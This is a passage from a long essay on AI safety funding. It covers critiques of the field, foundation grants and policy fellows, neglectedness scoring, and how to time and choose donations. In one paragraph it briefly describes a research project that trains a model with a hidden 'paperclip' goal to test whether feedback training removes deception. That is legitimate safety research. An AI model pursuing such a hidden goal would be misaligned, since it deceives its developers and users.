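Only the fall of 0.42 supports the critics, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. It did not recur in the third experiment, where the reported figures imply a 95 percent range of about −0.2 to +0.4. That range is consistent with a small distraction effect but not with one as large as the earlier result suggested.

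Reading five headlines once is very different from following months of news coverage. The participants also rated each danger separately, so they could rate them all highly, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on one subject can't spend it on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence against theidea that individuals are simply distracted, but not as an answer to questions about political agendas, funding or regulators' attention.

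### Legislators and foundations

Government actions in 2023 offer some weaker evidence about whether AI safety crowds out other concerns. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to oppose biased AI, had warned that a focus on hypothetical harms diverts money and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI Safety Summit in November better supports the claim. Three of its four discussions of risk covered dangers related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies were already dealing with those issues.

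Grants from two large American foundations to groups that work on present harms rose after the warnings.

| Foundation and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| Ford, Distributed AI Research Institute | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| MacArthur, AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |

In November 2023, ten American philanthropies also promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how many years. Donors had clearly not abandoned this work. But the foundations may have decided on some of the 2023 grants before the warnings, and nobody knows what they would have given if there had been no warnings. ChatGPT increased interest in every subject related to AI, which could hide a diversion of money or attention. A better test would compare how legislative committees used their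 time before and after hearing testimony on existential risk, with similar committees that heard none as a control group.

The claim that AI safety crowds out other concerns is most plausible for legislators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that people feel Congress will act once on AI and then stop paying attention (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, 2023). If that is right, a law on existential risk could take the place of a law on bias.

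Competition for money is less of a problem. Suppose each dollar of safety funding does $5 worth of good but leads other donors to withdraw 20 cents from work that does $3 of good per dollar. That withdrawal loses 60 cents of good, so the safety dollar still does a net $4.40 of good. It would do net harm only if it displaced more than $1.67 from the other work. Funders can also reduce the conflict by supporting work that helps with both kinds of danger, such as outside audits, incident reporting and liability rules.

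### The half-billion-dollar claim

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, argues that effective altruist donors built the field with about half a billion dollars. In a later post on X, reproduced on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*, she wrote that two summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, left out the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. She put the corrected totals at about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

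Half a billion dollars is a plausible total for donations up to 2023. By then Coefficient Giving, under its old name Open Philanthropy, had granted $330 million, two thirds of that sum. But the total depends heavily on what it includes. The $500 million cannot include everything that Bankman-Fried and his associates gave or promised, which alone came to more than $530 million. Adding the Future of Life Institute's $665 million, whether or not the institute has spent it, more than doubles the $500 million. All of these sums predate the large grants of 2026.

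Weiss-Blatt describes the field as a top-down movement and accuses effective altruism of hiding its aims. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, she argues that effective altruism's leaders used global poverty to attract recruits, hoping to interest them in existential risk. She quotes several influential members who wanted to keep AI out of publicity, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who in 2013 called existential risk "the actual plot". The quotations show that this view was common, but not that everyone followed a single plan. One of her own sources, a 2019 guide for members, recommends mentioning a wide range of causes so that newcomers do not feel misled.

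Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, went further and blamed Americans' distrust of AI on "propaganda money" from these donors. He cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for the poll to show that the donors' money caused the distrust. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, so warnings of extinction probably explain little of the distrust.

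A spokesperson for the funder told Roytburg that it supports nonpartisan work to manage the risks of AI and realise its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that some wealthy people's belief in a risk is no argument against it. He is right, but agreement among dozens of organisations with the same funder is weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent ones.

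More donors would help with this. Coefficient Giving says it is glad that other funds and advisers operate independently of it. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, an appeal for the Long-Term Future Fund, estimates that $1 million pays for about 10 years of one person's work. At that rate, a second funder could support 100 people for $10 million a year, about 1 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

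### Policy fellows in Washington

The best-documented case of concentrated influence involves government staff. Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading work on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology since 2019, and more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation in spring 2023.

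Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest because the fellows could help write rules for companies with ties to their funder. One such proposed rule would require a licence for advanced AI development, and Raji feared that only a few large companies could meet its terms.

Open Philanthropy answered that the rules it favoured would burden the largest companies most, and that it took no active part in choosing or placing fellows. Horizon said the programme pursued no particular policy goals and didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Both pointed out that other organisations fund similar fellows. However, in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity and expected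 no particular worldview.

The companies also disagreed on licensing, which OpenAI's chief executive supported and Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed because it "looks like picking winners". Most of Politico's evidence shows that the fellows had access, not that they changed legislation. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that by 2025 effective altruists had allies among national security hawks, who also wanted to restrict exports of advanced chips to China.

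Access is still valuable, and lawmakers should know who pays the people who advise them. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the US Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, hoped government offices would one day employ enough experts of their own to make such fellowships unnecessary. Congress could do this by paying for the staff itself.

### Scrutiny that depends on AI wealth

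The newer worry is that the people who check AI companies will depend on money from those companies. Stan's main example is Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Redwood receives funding from Coefficient Giving, which expects much of its own growth to come from AI wealth.

Coefficient Giving and Anthropic have close personal and financial ties. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares to a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. That removes the motive of personal profit, but the non-profit still has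 more to give away when Anthropic does well.

The ties could bias evaluators. An evaluator that hopes for grants from Anthropic's staff may go easy on Anthropic or be harder on competitors such as OpenAI. The same hopes could influence which organisations exist. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. Elmore is a disappointed applicant, and Coefficient Giving may have had other reasons to refuse. Transformer also gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving.

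Anthropic matches its employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. A safety organisation that kept such shares would own part of a company it might have to criticise. It could sell them immediately but would still depend on the next gift. Evaluators could limit how much of their budget comes from any one company's staff, and donors could pay several years in advance into a fund whose managers choose the recipients. Governments could also pay for some of the work, though a government that wants its own country's companies to win may not be neutral either.

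### Safety research that helps build AI

The best-known example of safety work that may have sped up AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Workers judge an AI system's answers, and developers use the judgements to build a model of what people prefer, which they use to train the system. Safety researchers, including Christiano and Amodei, helped develop the method in 2017, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT follow instructions and hold a conversation.

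If ChatGPT caused the surge of investment, as Swoboda and colleagues suggest, then safety research may be partly responsible for it. Their explanation strengthens the claim that safety methods, rather than talk of extinction, created the boom.

Defenders can reply that companies had strong commercial reasons to find such a method anyway, so the research may have saved them only a few months. The method also made AI systems less likely to give harmful answers. Nobody has measured how much sooner it brought useful chatbots, so the size of the harm is unknown.

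A funder can still work out how much a safety method must reduce risk to outweigh the harm of speeding up AI. Suppose an extra year of preparation would remove 12 percent of the risk, or about 1 percent for each month. A method that brings dangerous AI two months closer would then have to remove more than 2 percent of the risk. Methods that make products more useful have to reduce risk by more than research on detecting deception or securing models against theft, because that research does less to advance capabilities.

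Some safety research also gives companies a reason to build advanced systems. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 project in which Evan Hubinger planned to train a version of Anthropic's model Claude with the secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether training from human feedback would remove the deception. Experiments like this need a capable model, and Anthropic argues that a company can't lead on safety without building one. Outside researchers with access to a company's models can do some of this work without adding another competitor.

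The charge that the field does harm also extends to its early funding of AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz later invested in Anthropic. Both companies went on to lead the race to build more capable AI. The funder says the grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and Moskovitz says he invested to address safety and promised to put any returns into philanthropy. Those intentions don't establish what effect the money had. By 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, more than 400 times the grant, but early money can have an outsized effect because it helps a new organisation recruit staff and attract other backers.

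### Safety as a source of credibility

Müller and Spielkamp argue that safety research also lets companies look responsible while they avoid accountability for harms they already cause. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira's complaint about Anthropic is that if people who fear AI build it, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Rob Miles, debating Shapira, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem but agreed that it would be better if no company were moving towards superintelligence.

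Sacks made nearly the opposite accusation, that Anthropic spreads fear to bring about regulation that will hold back its competitors. Albergotti, who has covered technology companies for many years, thinks Anthropic's leaders are sincere. But their sincerity would not refute Shapira's argument, because an honest safety team can still make a dangerous project look acceptable.

How safety research affects a company's reputation depends partly on what the researchers are free to publish. A team that can report serious faults before a product's release gives customers and officials information they would otherwise lack, while publishing only good news is more like advertising. Donors who fund research inside or alongside a company can therefore ask that the researchers have the right to publish. They have little reason to pay for research that a profitable company could easily afford.

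### A smaller field or a different one

Most of these objections do not argue for spending less overall.

| Objection | When it would justify less work | What would answer it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Safety takes up time that legislators would have used for something more valuable | Work on audits, incident reports and liability, which serves both concerns |
| Few donors | One funder's mistakes spread through the field, and nobody else will pay | More independent funders, and disclosure of who pays advisers |
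| Dependence on AI wealth | An evaluator can't find enough money without a conflict of interest | Limits on each source, payment in advance, and public money |
| Faster AI | A method brings the danger closer by more than it lowers the risk | Research that does little to improve products |
| Credibility for companies | Researchers cannot publish unfavourable results | A right to publish, and more work outside companies |

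The objection that safety work can speed up AI is the strongest reason to cut particular grants, because a harmful project should not get money however large the field's budget is. The objection that the field relies on few donors is instead a reason to raise more money from people who now give nothing. Dependence on AI wealth may force a choice between size and independence. An evaluator that refuses gifts from AI companies' staff may have to stay small, but a larger one that accepts them could achieve less if officials do not trust it.

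## Turning neglectedness into a funding decision

Many funders compare causes partly by how little money each one already gets. AI safety looked exceptionally promising by that test when the field spent a few million dollars a year. It now gets more than a billion, and under the usual scoring method that increase can shrink a large lead over another cause to a small one, or put AI safety behind a cause it used to narrowly beat. The method helps funders find causes that deserve a closer look, but it is too rough for choosing grants, which requires estimating what a particular grant would add.

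### Three ratios

Coefficient Giving devised the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, and 80,000 Hours later developed a numerical version with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, each factor is a ratio:

- importance = good done / share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
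- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

When a funder multiplies the three factors, the middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* points out that this is the marginal return, the figure a funder wants. Suppose a problem will kill a million people and gets $100 million a year, and 1 percent more money would solve 0.01 percent of it. An extra $1 million would then save 100 lives, at $10,000 each.

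If returns are logarithmic, 1 percent more money solves the same share of the problem whatever the budget, so tractability stays constant as the field grows and only neglectedness falls, in inverse proportion to the budget. If returns diminish faster than that, tractability falls too. Feng adds that neglect raises the value of the next dollar only where returns diminish as spending rises.

Tractability used to be judged by impression. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (80,000 Hours, 2017) redefined it as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. A doubling is far larger than a marginal increase, and if returns are logarithmic, the average dollar in it does only 69 percent as much good as the first. This ratio is the same for every cause, so it doesn't change their ranking.

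### What a fifteenfold rise in spending does to the ranking

80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where a two-point difference represents a tenfold difference, so users can add the scores instead of multiplying the factors. A cause that gets $100 million a year scores 6 for neglectedness, and one that gets $1 billion scores 4. AI safety could plausibly get $1.5 billion in 2026 if other donors add $500 million to the $1 billion expected from Coefficient Giving. It would then score 3.6.

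The table compares AI safety at both budgets with two other causes. The 5 percent risk from AI is the middle estimate, and the $1 billion for pandemics is the rough figure quoted earlier for biological catastrophes. The other inputs are invented.

| Cause | Existential risk | Share of it that doubling the budget removes | Yearly budget | Importance | Tractability | Neglectedness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
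| AI safety, earlier budget | 5% | 1% | $100 million | 15.4 | 4 | 6 | 25.4 |
| AI safety, 2026 budget | 5% | 1% | $1.5 billion | 15.4 | 4 | 3.6 | 23.0 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1% | 1% | $1 billion | 14 | 4 | 4 | 22.0 |
| A small, obscure risk | 0.1% | 1% | $10 million | 12 | 4 | 8 | 24.0 |

When AI safety receives $100 million a year, the next dollar does 50 times as much good there as in pandemic prevention, and five times as much as it would against the obscure risk. At $1.5 billion a year, those ratios fall to 3.3 and one third.

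These gaps are within the method's margin of error. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the totals differ by at least 4 points, and treats a difference of 3 or less as closer to a tie. It also doubts the largest gaps in its scores, which imply that some causes are 10,000 times as effective as others. A fifteenfold rise in spending lowers a cause's total by 2.4 points, so it can't reverse a ranking that 80,000 Hours would have been confident in.

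The table also assumes that only the budget has changed. Funders increased their spending partly because they came to believe that the risk was greater and the research more productive. Someone who has raised their estimate of the risk from 1 to 5 percent, and believes that doubling the budget now removes three times as large a share of that risk, should value the next dollar exactly as much as before.

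The score also depends on whether one counts money or people. The scale gives 6 points for either 1,000 full-time staff or $100 million, which works out to $100,000 per person. If the field has 3,000 people and $1.5 billion, or $500,000 per person, it scores about 5 for people but 3.6 for money. 80,000 Hours tells users to take the lower score. That is reasonable for a donor, but the field may be much less crowded for a researcher who could supervise others.

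### Whether academic research counts

Every score also depends on whose work counts as part of the field. Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that the usual figures, such as "fewer than 100 people", missed much relevant academic work. For example, robustness research makes AI systems both more capable and safer, and some of it may still help with much more advanced systems.

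Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and then filtered them:

relevant share = (share on capabilities × its overlap with short-term safety + share on short-term safety) × overlap of short-term with long-term safety.

Suppose that 80 percent of 90,000 academics work on capabilities and another 5 percent work directly on short-term safety. If a twentieth of the capabilities work overlaps with short-term safety, and a tenth of short-term safety research helps in the long term, the relevant share is 0.9 percent, or 810 people. Leech assumed that such work was 80 percent less effective than work aimed at the problem, so the 810 are equivalent to 162 dedicated researchers. One review of the dedicated field's publications in 2019 covered about 110. If only a hundredth of short-term safety research helps in the long term, the 162 fall to 16. Leech warned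 readers not to trust the model's average results, and claimed only that the academic contribution was probably at least of the same order of magnitude as the field's own.

In the comments, one reader gave Leech a 30 percent chance of being roughly right. This reader thought people who set out to work on AI safety had done about 70 percent of the useful work, because the field's central problems need focused attention. Leech's own examples gave this view some support, since the nine academic contributions came from two decades, while two from the dedicated field in 2019 alone seemed more significant.

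The disagreement affects the neglectedness score less than it seems to. If the dedicated field does 70 percent of the useful work, counting the rest lowers the score by 0.3 points. If academics contribute as much as the field does, counting their work lowers it by 0.6 points. They would have to contribute nine times as much as the field to lower it by 2 points.

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied that nearly every cause gets similar help from outside, so the ranking of causes changes only if AI safety gets more than the others. He thought this help probably made AI safety look less neglected compared with climate change, but perhaps not compared with other very small causes. Leech also concluded that the field's priority should probably stay the same. More importantly, he predicted that academic work would keep growing and might eventually dwarf the dedicated field's. A count of self-described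 safety organisations would then become steadily less informative.

### Double counting, hopeless causes and circularity

A funder can easily count outside work twice. Suppose the field spends $1.5 billion and other people's research is worth another $1.5 billion to it. Then 1 percent more money for the field raises the useful total by only half a percent, so tractability is half what it would be without the outside work. 80,000 Hours makes this adjustment under tractability and counts only direct spending under neglectedness. A funder who also enters $3 billion as the budget halves the result again, which values the next dollar at half what it is worth. The same double counting happens when someone calls a field intractable because the easy projects are gone, then marks it down again for the large budget that paid for them.

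A small budget may also mean that a problem is hopeless. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health but gets little direct research, partly because many scientists think it very hard to slow. Neglect is a good sign only if others stay away for bad reasons, such as placing little value on future generations. A funder can adjust for the chance that a problem is hopeless. If a cause gets a tenth of a rival's money and is otherwise equal, its next dollar does ten times as much good. That advantage falls to five times if there is a 50 percent chance that nothing can be done, and disappears at 90 percent.

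For AI safety, this doubt was stronger in 2014, when almost nobody had looked for projects to fund. Since then, funders have examined many proposals and raised their spending. The field is now much less neglected, but its small size is no longer a sign that everyone who looked found nothing worth doing.

Other critics consider the framework circular. To score tractability, a funder has to know what share of the problem doubling the budget would solve. A funder who knows that share, the current budget and the value of solving the problem can already calculate the good done per dollar. The best defense of using three factors is that people find the separate questions easier to answer. Few could say what $1,000 does for AI safety, but many have a view on how bad a catastrophe would be, and anyone can look up the budget.

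A direct estimate is better where good data exist. 80,000 Hours agrees, and recommends its framework mainly for work whose results are very hard to predict, such as political advocacy and original research. AI safety as a whole is that kind of work. But a single grant can be easier to judge than the whole field, because a donor can ask what the team would do with the money and who would otherwise pay.

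### How funders use neglectedness

Coefficient Giving says it applies the three criteria to both causes and individual grants. Its definition of neglectedness is narrower than the formula's because it prefers causes that get little attention from others, "particularly other major philanthropists". It can therefore treat a cause as neglected even if companies or governments spend a lot on it.

In global health, the funder has gone further and tried to equalise marginal returns, as described in a paper it published as Open Philanthropy. If the last dollar spent on one programme does $3 worth of good and the last dollar spent on another does $5, the funder should move money to the second until the two are equal. The rules for the *Open Prompt* in its Cause Exploration Prizes, a competition for new causes, state the bar as a social return of 1,000 times the money spent. AI safety has no agreed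 measure of success for calculating such a multiple, so funders there have to rely more on judgement.

80,000 Hours has kept AI at the top of its list while the field has grown. In 2022, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* called the problem "very neglected" and counted about 300 people working on it. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* now puts the number at about 1,000 for AI alignment and control, and only tens for many other risks. On 80,000 Hours' scale, that growth lowers AI's score by 1 point. The organization's profile of power-seeking AI also mentions new empirical evidence and that powerful systems are now expected sooner, both of which raise the problem's importance.

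People also mean different things by "neglected". In the discussion that Rockwell began in 2023, Jackson Wagner said he would call AI safety "non-neglected" when it resembled the campaign against climate change, with hundreds of billions of dollars in government spending and perhaps tens of thousands of people working on strategy and laws alone. He contrasted this with the much weaker claim that AI safety is no longer so neglected that everybody should work on it regardless of their talents. Both can be true at once, and only the weaker one affects where a donor should give next.

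### The claim of 2 to 5 times

A cause can be crowded on average and still contain neglected work. This idea underlies Coefficient Giving's claim that outside donors can make grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal grant from Good Ventures, its main partner. Coefficient Giving argued that Good Ventures is limited in what it can fund, and that a field with one dominant funder will miss opportunities that funder overlooks. When Coefficient Giving was slow to expand its support for technical research, the independent AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of that work.

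The appeal shows no calculation behind the multiple, and it invites anyone who gives at least $250,000 a year to make contact.

Part of the multiple may come from matching, because each outside dollar can let a grantee accept another from Good Ventures. The donor should not count that second dollar in full, since Good Ventures would otherwise have spent it on something else. If the grantee's work is *v* times as valuable as Good Ventures' marginal grant, the donor's dollar is worth

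*v* + (*v* − 1) = 2*v* − 1.

If a grantee is no better than the marginal grant, the multiple is 1 and the match adds nothing. To reach a multiple of 2 to 5 through matching alone, the grantee's work has to be 1.5 to 3 times as valuable as the marginal grant.

### Work that lacks funders

*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* recommends looking for neglected solutions as well as neglected problems. Several kinds of AI safety work have trouble getting money from the main funders for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work.

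| Kind of work | Why the main sources may not pay | Who could |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy groups | Good Ventures may be a poor fit, and a conservative donor gives them more credibility | Conservative donors |
| European policy groups | They have more influence with recognisably European funding | European donors |
| Outside evaluators of AI companies | Money from a company's staff could compromise them | Donors without shares in AI companies, and governments |
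| Campaigns to halt AI development | Donors who work in AI may not want to fund their industry's opponents | Donors outside the industry |
| Election campaigns | US law bars charitable foundations from supporting candidates | Individuals, within legal limits |
| Very small or new projects | Investigating them takes scarce staff time | Small funds and people who know the founders |

Transformer expects that PauseAI, MIRI and a group called Evitable will get little of the Anthropic money.

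Small projects may also lose two of their usual sources of funding. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, the Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund both plan a final round of grants in late 2026. Donors who relied on these funds to choose projects for them will need a new adviser.

To compare subjects, a donor can divide each one's share of the risk by its share of the field's budget. Suppose that theft of AI models accounts for a tenth of the risk, that preventing it gets $50 million of the field's $1.5 billion, and that doubling the spending on any subject would solve the same proportion of it. The next dollar then does three times as much good in preventing theft as in the average subject. The donor has to use the same definition of a subject for both shares. Anyone can make a topic look neglected by defining it so narrowly that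 nobody else works on it, but its share of the risk then shrinks as well.

Some gaps, such as software that makes models harder to steal, remain because no good applicant has come forward, so another donor with the same offer would probably do no better. Helping to find a founder is more useful in such cases.

### Giving before the Anthropic money arrives

The value of a donation depends on the field's size next year as well as its size now. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, considered drawing on his savings to give more before Anthropic's staff could sell their shares. He imagined a charity that would get $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all now or half in each year. The $100,000 that could go to either year would raise this year's budget by 9 percent or next year's by 1 percent.

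If returns are logarithmic in each year's budget, the $100,000 does nearly nine times as much good this year as it would next year. More generally, if a budget will grow by some factor, a dollar now does that many times as much good as a dollar next year. For an organisation that expects to grow by 44 percent, as Epoch AI might, giving now is 1.44 times as good. In that case, a donor who could find a grant twice as good by spending another year on research would do more good by waiting.

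Kaufman treats each year separately in his example, which suits hiring better than research. If the good done depends on everything ever spent on a problem, the total at the end of next year is the same whether a donor gives now or next year, and giving early only produces the results sooner. His case is therefore strongest for grants that prepare an organisation to use more money later, such as the salary of a manager who can supervise new staff. He recommends such grants too, based on his experience of expanding his own programme.

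He also said he could be wrong if Anthropic failed, if its staff had to wait a long time to sell their shares, or if they preferred other causes. The first two now look less likely. When he wrote, a prediction market's median date for the company's stock market debut was June 2027, but the company went public in November 2026. Many employees still cannot sell before spring 2027, so the period he had in mind may have only months left. It is still uncertain which causes they will support.

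The argument for giving early is strong for technical research groups that Anthropic's staff are likely to fund. It is weaker for a campaign to halt AI development, which can expect little money from them, so a gift in 2028 may be worth as much to it as one today, unless the danger arrives before then.

### From funding bar to grant

Suppose a donor has $200,000, enough for about two years of one person's work, and would otherwise give it to GiveWell's recommended charities.

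1. **Set the bar.** At $5,000 a life, the charities would save 40 people.
2. **Express the bar as a share of the risk.** A 5 percent risk to 8 billion people means 400 million expected deaths, so the grant has to remove one part in 10 million. At a risk of 1 percent it has to remove one part in 2 million, and at 20 percent one part in 40 million.
3. **Check whether an ordinary grant would pass.** With logarithmic returns and a field that spends $1.5 billion a year, it would if doubling that budget for a year removed at least 0.05 percent of a 5 percent risk, or 0.26 percent of a 1 percent risk. A donor who expects less needs an unusually good grant or another cause.
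4. **Find out why the work lacks money.** The organisation can say which funders refused it, and the donor can ask one of them for the reason. A conflict of interest or a shortage of staff time is encouraging. A poor record is not.
5. **Allow for money that would have come anyway.** Suppose the grant would do three times as much good as the bar requires, but there is a 60 percent chance that another funder would have paid and would now spend its money on something that only just meets the bar. The gift is then worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1, or 1.8 times the bar.
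6. **Choose the date.** The donor should ask what the organisation would do with the money now and what it would do with it in a year. If it expects much larger gifts soon and can hire someone to prepare for them, the money should go now.
7. **Write down what the grant should achieve.** A forecast made before the money goes out, such as a finished tool that two AI companies use within 18 months, gives the donor something to check before renewing.
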